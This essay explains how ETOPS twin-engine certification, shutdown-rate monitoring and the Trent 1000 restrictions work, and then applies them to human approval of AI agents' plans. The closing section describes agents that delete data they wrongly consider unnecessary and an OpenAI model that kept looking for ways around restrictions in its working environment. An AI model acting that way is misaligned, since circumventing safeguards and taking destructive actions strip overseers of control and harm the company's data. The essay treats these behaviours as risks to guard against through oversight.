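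The test is harsher than ordinary flying. Technicians unbalance the two main rotors so that the engine vibrates at 90 percent or more of the maker's recommended limit for engines in service. The anti-ice system runs for about a third of the cycles, and at least 50 starts come after the engine has been off for at least three hours.

Because vibration can drift during the test, the FAA converts it to a constant level that would have done the same damage:

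equivalent level = [(C₁ × A₁^5.68 + C₂ × A₂^5.68 + …) ÷ C]^(1/5.68).

Here C₁ is the number of cycles at vibration level A₁, and so on, and C is the target number of cycles. The exponent comes from experience with fatigue in metals. If an engine ran 1,500 cycles at 100 percent of the limit and 1,500 at 85 percent, the equivalent level would be 94 percent. The formula also shows how much the 10 percent allowance matters. A test at a constant 90 percent does

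0.9^5.68 = 0.55,

or only 55 percent of the damage of a test at the full limit. The FAA recommends starting at 100 percent, though mainly to avoid having to run extra cycles if the level falls.

The test also includes three simulated diversions at maximum continuous thrust, each as long as the diversion time the manufacturer is seeking approval for, so a 180-minute approval requires nine hours at that thrust. The FAA's guidance adds 15 minutes of holding and a one-minute go-around, or abandoned landing, to each diversion. The last diversion must come within the final 100 cycles, when the engine is most worn. The test shows that a worn engine can complete a long diversion, but nine hours of running one engine is too little to show how often such engines would fail.

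Afterwards, engineers take the whole engine apart. The FAA will not accept any damage that could have led to a shutdown or loss of thrust before an airline's normal inspections would have found it.

### Tests of the whole aircraft

If the aircraft needs its auxiliary power unit for ETOPS, one unit must also complete 3,000 cycles and be fully disassembled. If the crew may have to start the unit in flight, it must be able to start at any altitude up to the aircraft's maximum or 45,000 feet, whichever is lower, and run for the rest of the flight.

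The manufacturer then flies at least one aircraft with each type of engine on simulated ETOPS flights. These include diversions of the maximum length, some on one engine and some with the worst system failures that could occur in service. The aircraft also stands repeatedly in humid or bad weather before long flights at cruising altitude, because trapped water may freeze on such flights but is unlikely to freeze on a test stand at sea level.

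During these flights, the staff must follow the operating and maintenance procedures that the manufacturer recommends to airlines. The manufacturer must also validate all procedures for the systems that matter most to ETOPS. It may then find confusing instructions during testing, before airlines use them on flights over an ocean.

To pass, the aircraft must have failures of about the same type and frequency as those expected on aircraft that already have ETOPS approval. The manufacturer reports significant problems to the FAA as they occur and gives the agency time to review each proposed fix. The FAA explained in 2007 that this reporting continues in early service so that engineers can correct a problem before it causes more shutdowns. Under Early ETOPS, some of the assessment therefore happens after approval, while the aircraft is carrying passengers.

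### The 777 enters service

The FAA approved the 777 with Pratt & Whitney engines for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, and the aircraft entered service in June. Approvals with General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines followed in October 1996. For each engine type, an engine had completed the 3,000-cycle ground test and an aircraft had flown 1,000 cycles, at least 500 of them with a worn engine installed. None of the 1,000-cycle programmes had a major engine failure, although other certification tests had revealed several design problems that the manufacturers had to correct.

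The FAA acknowledged in 1994 that manufacturers had generally needed a period of airline service to find problems that certification missed. But several recent aircraft with new or heavily modified engines had shown few problems during certification and had been reliable enough for ETOPS from their first day in service. The agency concluded that manufacturers could achieve this reliability deliberately through a demanding enough programme.

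The JAA in Europe were more cautious and initially approved diversion times of up to 120 minutes. This was closer to the older practice of requiring a year at 120 minutes before allowing 180, and it would keep the aircraft nearer to airports while any early faults emerged.

The 777's record, from the Federal Register, gives some support to both positions.

| Engine | FAA approval for 180 minutes | Highest 12-month shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Month |
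|---|---|---|---|
| Pratt & Whitney PW4000 | May 1995 | 0.018 | October 1996 |
| Rolls-Royce Trent | October 1996 | 0.016 | December 1997 |
| General Electric GE90 | October 1996 | 0.021 | July 1998 |

The FAA concluded that the engines' shutdown rates had stayed within the 0.02 limit, although the GE90's rate was slightly above it for one month. Each engine type went at least its first year of service without a shutdown.

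That first year without a shutdown weakens the argument that regulators should have waited. If the FAA had also limited the Pratt & Whitney 777 to 120 minutes for a year, the restriction would have ended in June 1996, two months before the first shutdown. Problems that did not stop an engine were more informative than the shutdown rate. One 777 had diverted in October 1995 because of low oil quantity, and another turned back in May 1996 because its engine was using too much oil.

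The FAA's table of significant engine problems on the 777 has 24 entries between October 1995 and November 1998, and it marks only eight as in-flight shutdowns. The agency worried at the time that its process had failed to find these faults. With two shutdowns in the year to October 1996, a rate of 0.018 implies that the Pratt & Whitney fleet had flown

2 ÷ 0.018 = 111 thousand engine-hours.

Two other flights in that period turned back with engine trouble. If those engines had also stopped, the rate would have been 0.036, well above the limit for 180 minutes.

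Some of the causes had little to do with the engine's design. Both Pratt & Whitney shutdowns involved plastic shipping caps. In the first, someone left a cap in an oil line during a fleet upgrade. A GE90 lost oil because someone overtightened the bolts on a filter cover. Testing can reveal that a part is easy to install incorrectly, but a team prepared for a certification test may not make the mistakes that mechanics at dozens of airlines later make.

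Even so, the old method would have kept the aircraft off long routes for years. The Pratt & Whitney fleet was flying 111,000 engine-hours a year, so it would probably have reached 250,000 engine-hours in 1997 and qualified for 180-minute diversions in 1998. Instead, the manufacturers and regulators corrected the early problems while the aircraft was in service, and the shutdown rates stayed close to or below the limit throughout.

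### Clues that engineers dismissed

The FAA reviewed the three 3,000-cycle tests and found that a more thorough inspection could have revealed most of the early failures. Engineers had taken the engines apart and recorded the condition of their parts. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service, but the inspectors had classed them as minor deviations, so nobody had to work out how they might develop.

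This was partly a flaw in the rules, because the 1994 conditions had not required engine makers to take the test engines apart. The 2003 revision required a full disassembly and an analysis of anything abnormal, including what could happen if the same condition appeared in service.

The FAA also dropped the 1,000-cycle flight test. It had chosen short, frequent flights because engines fail most often at high power. The shutdown rate is 6 to 16 times the whole-flight average during take-off and 2.5 to 4.5 times during climb. But the ground test already covered faults that appear after repeated starts and take-offs, and only 91 of the 1,000 flights had lasted two hours or more. The new flight test has no fixed number of cycles and concentrates on long flights and diversions.

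With this change, the agency began treating the flight test as a demonstration of capability rather than reliability. This more accurately describes what a few test aircraft can prove.

### The 737 that looked ready

The 737 Next Generation, an updated family of 737s that entered service in December 1997, is the clearest example of the risk of relying on tests. Boeing put it through much of the 777's programme, including the 3,000-cycle test, but not the 1,000 flights. Because it had also done well in testing, the FAA agreed to consider it for 120-minute approval after only 15,000 engine-hours of service.

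The fleet reached that figure in April 1998 without a shutdown. On 9 May, before the FAA had finished its assessment, an engine stopped. Five more shutdowns had occurred by the end of July, and the shutdown rate peaked at 0.085 per 1,000 engine-hours, against a limit of 0.05. Three separate faults caused the six shutdowns. Boeing and the engine maker, CFM, worked on each fault as it appeared, but the fleet was growing so fast that new shutdowns occurred before they could fix the earlier faults. The FAA approved the aircraft about a year after it entered service, when the fleet had flown more than 300,000 engine-hours and its shutdown rate had fallen to 0.020.

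The missing flight test probably made little difference, because the first shutdown came after about 30,000 engine-hours and the test's 1,000 flights would have added only 6,000, even at three hours each. The FAA therefore concluded that, although serious failures in testing can show that an aircraft is not ready, a lack of failures does not show that it is.

The FAA still thought early ETOPS provided adequate safety, because problem reports would have let it order repairs or withdraw approval. This was a weaker claim than in 1994, when it designed the conditions to produce the same reliability as service experience. By 2003 it accepted that design and testing could not guarantee that reliability, and relied on managing the remaining faults once the aircraft was flying. The 777's fleet was small enough for this to work. The FAA acknowledged that a fleet growing as fast as the 737's might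 need much more effort, and suggested that manufacturers of such aircraft might find the 250,000-hour method cheaper.

Surprisingly, the combined method in Appendix K still uses the 15,000-hour figure. An engine with a true shutdown rate of 0.085 per 1,000 hours would have more than a one-in-four chance of running that long without a shutdown. The stricter inspection of test engines offers some extra protection, but the service period adds little more.

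The sociologist John Downer argues that tests and calculations cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that regulators require of airliners. He thinks airliners are so reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from long service, including from accidents. The clues dismissed on the 777 fit his argument, since engineers recognised their importance only after the parts had failed in flight.

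The 737's engine was developed from one with an exceptional record, yet it had a much worse start than the engines of the all-new 777. This suggests that a manufacturer can't assume an updated design will inherit the reliability of the old one, although two aircraft can't settle the question, especially as their fleets grew at such different rates.

### The A350 goes beyond 180 minutes

The Airbus A350 took early ETOPS much further, gaining approval for 370 minutes before it entered service. The 777 had been in service for 16 years when it gained approval for 330. Airbus had to rely on tests and analysis, but it could draw lessons from the long record of Rolls-Royce's Trent family, which includes the A350's engine and one of those used on the 777.

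A longer diversion makes the predicted shutdown rate more important. For a 16-hour flight with a 370-minute diversion, EASA's formula gives a risk of losing both engines of

at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours: 0.8 in a billion per flight hour

at a rate of 0.02: 3.0 in a billion.

EASA's target is one in a billion. The engine meets it comfortably at the lower rate, but at the higher rate the risk is three times the target. At their worst, all three of the original 777 engines had rates closer to 0.02 than to 0.01. A new engine with the same pattern would miss the target in its second year, even if everyone had followed the process.

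Airlines need a separate approval, which reduces this risk. An airline must gain experience before it can plan the longest diversions, and this gives regulators time to learn about the engine. An approval like the A350's is easier to defend as permission for airlines to work towards 370-minute diversions than as proof that the engines are reliable enough from the first day.

### The 777-9 and its engine seal

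Boeing's newest 777, the 777-9, has been waiting for its ETOPS tests because of a part in its General Electric GE9X engines. Boeing plans to have 180-minute ETOPS approval when the aircraft enters service. The FAA certified the engine in September 2020, after about 5,000 hours and 8,000 cycles of testing, according to iXBT Live's *В США сертификация лайнеров Boeing 777-9 будет зависеть от одобрения авиадвигателей GE9X* (2026). GE had also completed the engine's own ETOPS tests and planned to send the FAA its final reports by the end of 2025, according to CAPA's *GE Aerospace CFO reports 'huge degree of confidence' in redesigned GE9X mid-seal*.

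In February 2026 GE disclosed that it was studying a possible durability problem with the mid-seal, a seal inside the engine. In April it announced that it had found the cause, and it then redesigned the part.

Boeing's account of the effect on its schedule changed during 2026. In June its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said he did not know when ETOPS testing would start but did not expect it to affect deliveries (Aviation Week, *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*, 2026). In July Boeing (2026) reported that the FAA had cleared another phase of certification flights and said it still expected the first delivery in 2027. By September the FAA's permission to start the ETOPS flights was on hold until the companies completed a plan for certifying the seal. Ortberg warned that this could affect the completion of tests in 2026 and deliveries planned for early 2027.

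GE's finance chief, Rahul Ghai, however, was confident that the seal problem would not delay the 777X's entry into service in 2027, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X* (2026). GE began shipping engines with the new seal in the third quarter and expected the FAA to approve the part by the end of the year, according to CAPA's *GE Aerospace expecting FAA certification for engines with upgraded mid-seal* (2026).

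On 22 October the FAA told the trade publication FlightGlobal that it would not certify the 777-9 until it had approved the new seal, but that the ETOPS tests could use engines without it. iXBT Live, which relayed the statement, cautioned that this did not mean the ETOPS flights had begun.

In November Lufthansa, the first customer, learned that it would not receive any 777-9s in the first quarter of 2027. It now hopes for deliveries in the second quarter and will keep more of its old four-engine A340s flying until then. *Долгожданные Boeing 777-9 снова задерживаются* (2026) reported the delay and stated that Boeing could not finish the remaining ETOPS tests until the FAA approved the seal. That claim is hard to reconcile with the FAA's October statement, unless Boeing has chosen to wait or some tests do need the new part. Singapore Airlines still expected its first aircraft in 2027, but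 Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026) reported that certification was heading for another delay.

The delay supports early ETOPS, since GE found the weakness before any airline flew the engine. But the weakness became public more than five years after the engine was certified, so a manufacturer with a tighter schedule might have found it only after the engine entered service.

Testing the aircraft with the old seal is a reasonable way to check its systems and its ability to divert, but those flights would provide no evidence about the new seal's durability. The FAA does not generally require another 3,000-cycle test after a major change to an engine already eligible for early ETOPS, although it may ask for other work case by case. The new seal could therefore enter service with much less running time than the old one.

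## How an approval is monitored, cut back or withdrawn

Some faults in an aircraft, or in an airline's maintenance, appear only after long service, so airlines and manufacturers must keep reporting failures after ETOPS flights begin. The FAA can respond by ordering repairs, shortening the permitted diversion time or withdrawing the approval.

### What happens after a shutdown

If a crew shuts down an engine over the Atlantic because it is losing oil, the airline must report this within 96 hours to the FAA office that oversees it. The airline must also investigate the cause and submit a correction that the office finds acceptable. Section 121.374 of the US rules requires these steps (eCFR, *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, as in force in August 2026).

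The 96-hour deadline also applies to surges in thrust, fuel leaks, engines that do not produce the thrust the crew want, and diversions caused by a fault in any aircraft system. The FAA therefore receives reports of many failures that do not count toward the shutdown rate.

Under section 21.4, which CustomsMobile reproduces as amended in March 2018, the aircraft and engine makers must each send the FAA a monthly report on the world fleet, or a quarterly one if the FAA agrees that the record is good enough. The report lists every shutdown, gives the 12-month shutdown rate, and names the airlines with their flying hours and diversion limits. If the design of a company's product caused a shutdown, that company must investigate it.

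One engine shutdown barely changes the shutdown rate of a large fleet. If the fleet flies 5 million engine-hours a year, one shutdown adds 0.0002 per 1,000 engine-hours to the rate. But if similar shutdowns accumulate, the manufacturers must issue service information, such as instructions to inspect or replace a seal, to keep the rate within its limit. Airlines may decide whether to adopt this information.

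The FAA can require a fix by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition. It can also use a directive to withdraw an aircraft's ETOPS approval. If several faults are each tolerable but together cause too many engine shutdowns, the agency can require fixes for all of them.

General Electric questioned this last power during the 2007 rulemaking. It pointed to FAA guidance under which a rate below 2 shutdowns in 10,000 flights was not an unsafe condition. On 10-hour flights, that works out at

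0.0002 ÷ 10 = 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours,

the same as the limit for 180-minute ETOPS. On two-hour flights it is 0.1, five times the limit. The FAA answered that the guidance was general advice for all kinds of flying. That was a sound reply, because the world fleet includes aircraft that fly only short routes, and a type that mostly flew such routes could pass General Electric's test with engines far too unreliable for an ocean crossing.

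The FAA watches aircraft with early ETOPS approval more closely. For the first 250,000 engine-hours, the manufacturer must track a longer list of problems, including precautionary reductions in thrust and unplanned engine removals, and propose solutions to them. For a twin-engine aircraft, the tracking then continues until the shutdown rate is within its limit and the FAA considers the rate stable.

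### Separate limits for manufacturers and airlines

The world-fleet limits for manufacturers largely match those for type design approval. Airlines have their own limits, which they compare with the rate for all engines of the same type on their ETOPS-approved aircraft.

| Longest diversion | World fleet: manufacturers must issue service information to stay within | Airline: must review its operations above |
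|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, then 0.02 once all ETOPS airlines have made the required fixes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes, or 207 in the North Pacific | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Longer | 0.01 | 0.02 |

All the rates are per 1,000 engine-hours. An airline that exceeds its limit must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and report its findings and any corrections to the FAA within 30 days.

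The airline limits are looser because they are a second line of defence. The FAA already expects airlines to aim for the world-fleet rate and investigate every shutdown. The wider review is for an airline whose normal reliability programme has failed to keep the rate down.

An airline's shutdown rate can also rise for reasons that have little to do with how well it is run, such as bad luck or a problem for which the manufacturer has not yet issued a fix. But the airline may have been slow to adopt an existing fix, or one of its own procedures may be causing the shutdowns. It cannot tell the cause from the rate alone, so it has to investigate.

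The airline's higher limits allow considerably more risk. Under the simple formula for independent failures, a three-hour diversion carries a risk of 5.4 in a billion per flight hour at a rate of 0.03, compared with 2.4 in a billion at 0.02. For a 330-minute diversion, the risk at the airline's limit of 0.02 is four times the risk at the world-fleet limit of 0.01. The airline's limits would be hard to accept as permanent standards, but they are more reasonable as points at which an investigation must begin.

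The British regulator and the JAA objected to putting the world-fleet limits into a regulation. They feared a manufacturer would be breaking the law as soon as a new aircraft had a few early shutdowns. The FAA replied that the rule requires manufacturers to issue service information as appropriate, and that the limits do not apply to an early ETOPS aircraft until its fleet has flown 250,000 engine-hours. This answers the legal objection but leaves the aircraft with the least service experience without a binding limit on its shutdown rate.

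### One shutdown in a small fleet

Airlines worried most about what a single shutdown would do to a small fleet. In the FAA's example, an airline's ten twins fly 73,000 engine-hours a year, so one shutdown gives a rate of

1 ÷ 73 = 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours.

That is above the world-fleet limit of 0.01 for the longest diversions. Because the rate covers 12 months, a shutdown in June keeps the airline above 0.01 until the following June, even if it never has another. A fleet ten times as large could have seven shutdowns in the same year and stay below 0.01.

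The looser airline limit of 0.02 partly solves this problem. The ten-aircraft fleet can have one shutdown without triggering a review of the whole operation, though a second would raise its shutdown rate to 0.027. With six aircraft or fewer, a single shutdown is enough to exceed the limit.

The FAA has said that it will not revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high shutdown rate. It first looks at the airline's corrections. If further shutdowns suggest that these are not working, it considers stronger action, though it recognises that a small fleet may need up to a year to bring its rate down. If it finds that a series of shutdowns has a common cause or comes from a systemic problem in the airline's ETOPS programme, it may reduce the permitted diversion time or revoke the approval until the airline corrects the problem.

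For small fleets, this leniency is easy to defend. If the engines' true rate is exactly 0.01, the ten-aircraft airline should expect 0.73 shutdowns a year. Assuming they happen at random, the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−0.73) = 52 percent.

A rule that revoked approval above 0.01 would therefore take it from about half of such airlines each year, even though their engines met the standard. With a limit of 0.02, about 17 percent would still lose approval. The 0.02 limit would also miss many airlines with a real problem. An airline with a true rate of 0.02, twice the world-fleet limit, would still have a 57 percent chance of having no more than one shutdown in a year.

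The argument is much weaker for large fleets. An airline with 100 aircraft would need 15 shutdowns in a year to exceed a rate of 0.02, and if its true rate were 0.01, the chance of that would be less than 1 percent. Bad luck would then be an unlikely explanation, and the FAA would have good reason to shorten the airline's permitted diversion time while the investigation continued. FAA policy allows this only after the agency has found a common or systemic cause, or after the corrections appear to have failed.

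The Air Line Pilots Association asked what shutdown rate above the limit the FAA would use to manage an airline, and what the consequences would be. The FAA clarified which limits applied to manufacturers and which to airlines, but did not name a rate at which an airline would lose its approval. Without a fixed rate, inspectors can consider the cause of each shutdown, but the outcome also depends on how willing they are to act.

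The cause of events can matter more than their number. The fuel leak on Air Transat Flight 236 followed an engine change, and an airline could repeat a mistake in that kind of work on every aircraft it maintains. One such event could therefore justify more concern than two engine shutdowns caused by birds.

### Checks between flights

Section 121.374 requires a series of routine checks to establish whether a particular aircraft is fit to cross an ocean on a given day, which an airline cannot judge from the past year's shutdown rate.

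Immediately before each ETOPS flight, maintenance staff must check the condition of every system important to ETOPS. They also review the maintenance records, inspect the aircraft inside and out, and determine the oil levels and oil consumption of the engines and auxiliary power unit. Only people trained in the airline's ETOPS procedures may carry out the ETOPS tasks, and an authorised person must sign for the whole check. In the United States, that person needs a mechanic's certificate covering both airframes and engines. The FAA waives the check before the return flight for certain 75-minute operations.

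Airlines watch oil use especially closely because a small leak may do no harm on a two-hour flight but empty the tank on a ten-hour one. At each ETOPS departure, the airline compares the amount of oil it adds with the engine's running average. Suppose an engine normally uses 0.2 litres an hour and the manufacturer allows 0.6. After a ten-hour flight, a mechanic has to add 4 litres instead of the usual 2. The engine is still within the manufacturer's limit, but the sudden doubling suggests a leak or a worn seal.

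Engine-condition monitoring detects slower changes. The airline tracks measurements such as rotor speed and exhaust temperature to make sure the engine could power a long diversion without exceeding its limits. An engine that stays within those limits in normal cruise may still exceed them at diversion power. For example, if a new engine's exhaust temperature at diversion power is 40°C below the limit, and wear raises it by 10°C every 2,000 hours, the margin disappears after 8,000 hours. The airline has to repair or replace the engine before then.

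A parts control programme ensures that mechanics fit the right versions of parts. An ETOPS approval may accept only the newer version of a pump, even if either version can be used on domestic flights. The configuration, maintenance and procedures document that comes with the type design approval lists the approved versions, any special inspections and any limits on how long parts may stay in use. EASA says its version can also restrict which equipment may be out of order at departure.

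Airliners often depart with something broken. Each airline has a minimum equipment list, based on a master list for the aircraft type, which sets out what may be out of order and for how long. The list is often stricter for ETOPS flights because the aircraft may need its backup systems for several hours. A twin with a failed generator might be allowed to fly overland but not across an ocean. The airline then can't use that aircraft for ETOPS flights until mechanics repair it, and the FAA doesn't have to take any action.

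Once approved, the airline must also send the FAA every substantial change to the maintenance or training procedures on which the approval was based, and wait for the agency to finish its review before making the change.

These controls work best against known faults and faults that develop gradually, and less well against a design weakness that appears only during a long diversion, as happened with an engine type used on the Boeing 787.

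### The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000

In April 2018 the FAA restricted ETOPS flights by 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 Package C engines. Broken blades and seals had caused several engine failures over the previous year, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many other engines. The immediate reason for the restriction, however, was a discovery about how one engine would behave after the other had stopped.

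The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) describes the defect in the engine's intermediate-pressure compressor, one of several sets of spinning blades that squeeze the incoming air. Each blade has a frequency at which it vibrates most easily. At high thrust, and at certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow through the engine made the second row of blades vibrate at that frequency. This gradually weakened the metal until a blade could crack and break, which could stop the engine.

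If one of the two engines stops in cruise, the crew normally raise the other to maximum continuous thrust and may leave it there for hours. A diversion could therefore keep the only working engine in the conditions that damaged its blades. If those blades were already cracked, the engine was even more likely to fail before landing.

This undermined the usual calculation, which multiplies the chances of two independent failures, because the first failure now made the second more likely. EASA's formula allows for some of this by assuming that an engine at maximum continuous thrust fails at twice its overall rate, but a defect triggered by high thrust could raise the rate much further. The FAA called the increase significant but gave no figure.

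The fleet's shutdown rate could not have revealed the danger, so engineers had to find it by studying the blades. Rolls-Royce counted 380 of the affected engines in service, according to *FAA moves on Rolls-Royce Trent engine troubles* (Creedy, 2018). If each ran for 5,000 hours a year, with a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, there would be 38 shutdowns in 1.9 million engine-hours. Even if the other engine then ran alone for three hours every time, the whole fleet would accumulate only 114 hours of single-engine running in a year.

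#### What the FAA restricted

The FAA cut the diversion-time limit for some Rolls-Royce-powered 787s from 330 minutes to 140 (AINonline, *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s*, 2018). At a one-engine speed of 400 knots, this reduced the radius of the circle around each alternate airport from 2,200 nautical miles to about 930, and its area by more than four fifths.

The 330 minutes were the aircraft's limit, as Australian Aviation's *FAA curtails Trent-powered 787 ETOPS flights over blade failure concerns* (2018) also explained, so an airline with 180-minute approval lost 40 minutes instead of 190. The directive banned ETOPS flights altogether for aircraft with three versions of the engine, the A2, C2 and E2.

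For the other versions, the directive also limited the aircraft's weight at the ETOPS entry point. The figures below are for a 787-9 with Trent 1000-J2 engines.

| Temperature on the diversion route | Maximum weight, no icing forecast | Maximum weight, icing forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Standard or colder | 240.6 tonnes | 206.5 tonnes |
| 15°C above standard | 230.4 | 195.1 |
| 25°C above standard | 204.6 | 169.0 |
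| More than 25°C above standard | No ETOPS | No ETOPS |

A lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay in the air, so the weight limits presumably kept the remaining engine away from the most damaging settings. Warm air and ice protection both make an engine work harder, which would explain why the limits were lower in those conditions. The aircraft also had to be able to cruise on one engine at or above a minimum altitude, which ranged from about 18,500 to 19,300 feet depending on the temperature.

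A 787-9 can weigh about 254 tonnes at takeoff. In cool, clear weather, the limit would mainly have affected very heavy flights that reached the entry point early. If icing was forecast in warm air, an airline might have had to reduce the weight of passengers, cargo or fuel by dozens of tonnes, or choose a route closer to airports.

These extra limits were important because a shorter diversion does not by itself cancel out a less reliable engine. Under the simple formula, cutting the time from 330 minutes to 140 offsets an increase in the remaining engine's failure rate of up to

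330 ÷ 140 = 2.4 times.

For an airline that already planned to 180 minutes, the cut offsets an increase of only about 1.3 times. The formula may understate the benefit, because it assumes a constant failure rate, whereas this damage built up with time. If the failure rate rose in proportion to the time spent at high thrust, the chance of failure would be proportional to the square of the diversion time, and the same two cuts would offset increases of 5.6 and 1.7 times.

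#### How quickly it took effect

The directive took effect on 17 April, the day it was published, and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. The FAA skipped the usual period for public comment because a loss of both engines could force an aircraft down away from an airport. Nine days later, after Boeing had revised the figures, the FAA replaced the directive with a second one of the same title and gave airlines four days to adopt the new figures.

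The FAA estimated the cost at $85 per aircraft, or $1,190 for the 14 affected aircraft on the US register. The estimate covered an hour's work on each flight manual. It excluded longer routes, lighter loads and replacement aircraft, which would have cost airlines far more.

Most of the affected aircraft belonged to airlines outside the United States. British Airways had to adjust some of its transatlantic routes, according to a Telegraph report cited in ch-aviation's *FAA further limits Trent 1000 ETOPS*. Airlines had long crossed the North Atlantic under 120- and 138-minute limits, so it was one of the easier oceans for these aircraft. A direct flight between California and Hawaii would have been harder, because the two are about 2,000 nautical miles apart and two 140-minute circles at 400 knots, one around each end, span less than 1,900.

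The FAA called both directives interim. The manufacturer was developing a modification to remove the unsafe condition, and the FAA said it might make further rules once the modification was approved and available. Even an airline with excellent maintenance could do little to speed this up, because the fault was in the design.

Before then, in January 2019, the FAA extended the ETOPS restriction to 787-8s with eight more models of the Trent 1000. The new directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2019), again cited the danger of running the remaining engine at high thrust for a long time.

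## What the rules suggest for approving the plans of AI systems

The FAA could shorten the 787's permitted diversion time within days because every ETOPS approval contains a time limit that the agency can lower. Companies that use AI agents also have to decide how much the agents may do before someone checks their work. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Under plan approval, a person or a separate system authorises part of this work before the agent begins it.

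Many AI assistants already have controls on single actions, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains. These controls block forbidden actions and ask the user about sensitive ones. But an agent that works for hours or days can take steps that each look acceptable and still reach a result nobody would have approved. Someone who reviews the whole plan is more likely to notice where it leads, provided the agent follows it.

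AI developers have already borrowed the safety case from industries such as aerospace. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Plan approval is narrower, since it covers one piece of work rather than a whole system. The FAA wrote the ETOPS rules only for aircraft, so applying them to an AI system's plans is an inference.

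### A database migration

Suppose that a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new system. The agent copies the data, switches the company's ordering website to the new database and then spends several hours adjusting it. The fallback is a 6-terabyte backup that staff make just before the switch. The company can manage without the database for 6 hours, or 360 minutes. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

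ETOPS measures the distance to an airport at one-engine speed, because an aircraft that needs the airport may already have lost an engine. The company should time its recovery in the same way. With both of its network links working, it can restore 1 gigabyte a second, so the backup takes

6,000 ÷ 1 = 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes.

If the failure has also taken out the faster link, the other carries only 0.4 gigabytes a second, and the time becomes

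6,000 ÷ 0.4 = 15,000 seconds, or 250 minutes.

The plan should use 250 minutes. It should also assume that the agent can't help, because the agent may have caused the failure. Staff therefore need to know how to restore the database by hand.

An airline names its ETOPS alternates in the dispatch release. The approval for the migration should likewise identify the exact backup, who can restore it and when it was last tested. A general assurance that the company keeps backups is not enough, because a backup may be unusable when it is needed, just as an adequate airport may be covered in fog on the day. The company should also confirm that the person on call will be available, since even a named alternate can fall through, as it did when Manchester turned the Ryanair crew away.

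In an emergency, a captain may land at an airport that isn't on the list. Giving an agent the same discretion would be unwise, because its judgement may be the problem. The agent should stop and hand over to a person.

Before the switch, the company can abandon the migration without affecting customers, who are still using the old database. Afterwards, the new database receives orders that the old one lacks. The switch therefore corresponds to the ETOPS entry point, and the agent should wait to switch until someone has checked the backup again. ETOPS relaxes the weather standard at this check, but a migration can usually wait until the next day, so the company has little reason to relax its standard.

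The company then has to reserve enough resources for the most demanding credible failure, as an airline reserves enough fuel for the critical fuel scenario. Here, that failure is the agent damaging both databases, which is credible because one mistaken command could do it if the agent has permission to change both.

| Step in the recovery | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the problem and stopping the agent | 30 minutes |
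| Restoring the backup over the slower link | 250 minutes |
| Checking the restored data | 40 minutes |
| Re-entering new orders from a separate log | 10 minutes for each hour since the backup |

If h is the number of hours since the backup, the recovery takes 320 + 10h minutes. It stays within the 360-minute limit as long as

h ≤ (360 − 320) ÷ 10 = 4 hours.

The agent may therefore work for up to 4 hours after the switch. It must then stop until staff have made and tested a new backup. If the company had used the normal restoration time of 100 minutes, it would have allowed the agent to work for 19 hours, and a recovery at the end of that period could take 510 minutes.

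The 30 minutes is the least certain figure in the table. A crew normally knows at once that an engine has stopped, but an agent can damage data in ways that nobody notices for days. The company should therefore keep older backups, and the agent should not have permission to alter any of them.

The fallback allows at most four hours, but the agent's reliability may justify much less. A company could start with 30-minute stretches and lengthen them as the agent builds a record, then shorten them if the agent needs the fallback more often. A record from short stretches may not carry over to long ones. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

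The agent's record should also cover the same kind of work as its plan. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of models, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run them, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In January METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the tasks a model could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when it had to operate a computer by sight. An agent that migrates databases well by typing commands might be far less reliable when it has to click through a control panel. The FAA offers a useful precedent, since it approves the longest diversions only for named regions or pairs of cities.

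### Task success and fallback failure

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. It also gives a horizon for 80 percent success. By contrast, ETOPS allows engines at most 1 to 5 shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours, depending on the diversion time.

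These numbers don't show that AI agents are thousands of times too unreliable for plan approval, because a failed task is different from a failed fallback. An agent succeeds at a task if it finishes the job, just as a flight succeeds if it reaches its planned destination. A fallback fails if the job has gone wrong and the company can't recover. A flight that diverts and lands safely has failed at its task, but its fallback has worked.

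Two imaginary agents show how far apart these quantities can be.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Migrations that fail | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Failed migrations that the company cannot undo | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Migrations that end in permanent loss of data | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Agent B finishes almost every job, but it is 20 times as likely as agent A to lose the data. This could happen if agent A stops whenever it is unsure, while agent B continues and deletes files that it wrongly considers unnecessary.

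A longer time horizon therefore doesn't by itself justify a longer approved stretch. It suggests that the company will need the fallback less often, but a more capable agent may be better at getting around the barriers that protect the fallback. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction in their working environment, but the model it built to work alone for very long periods often kept looking for a way around it.

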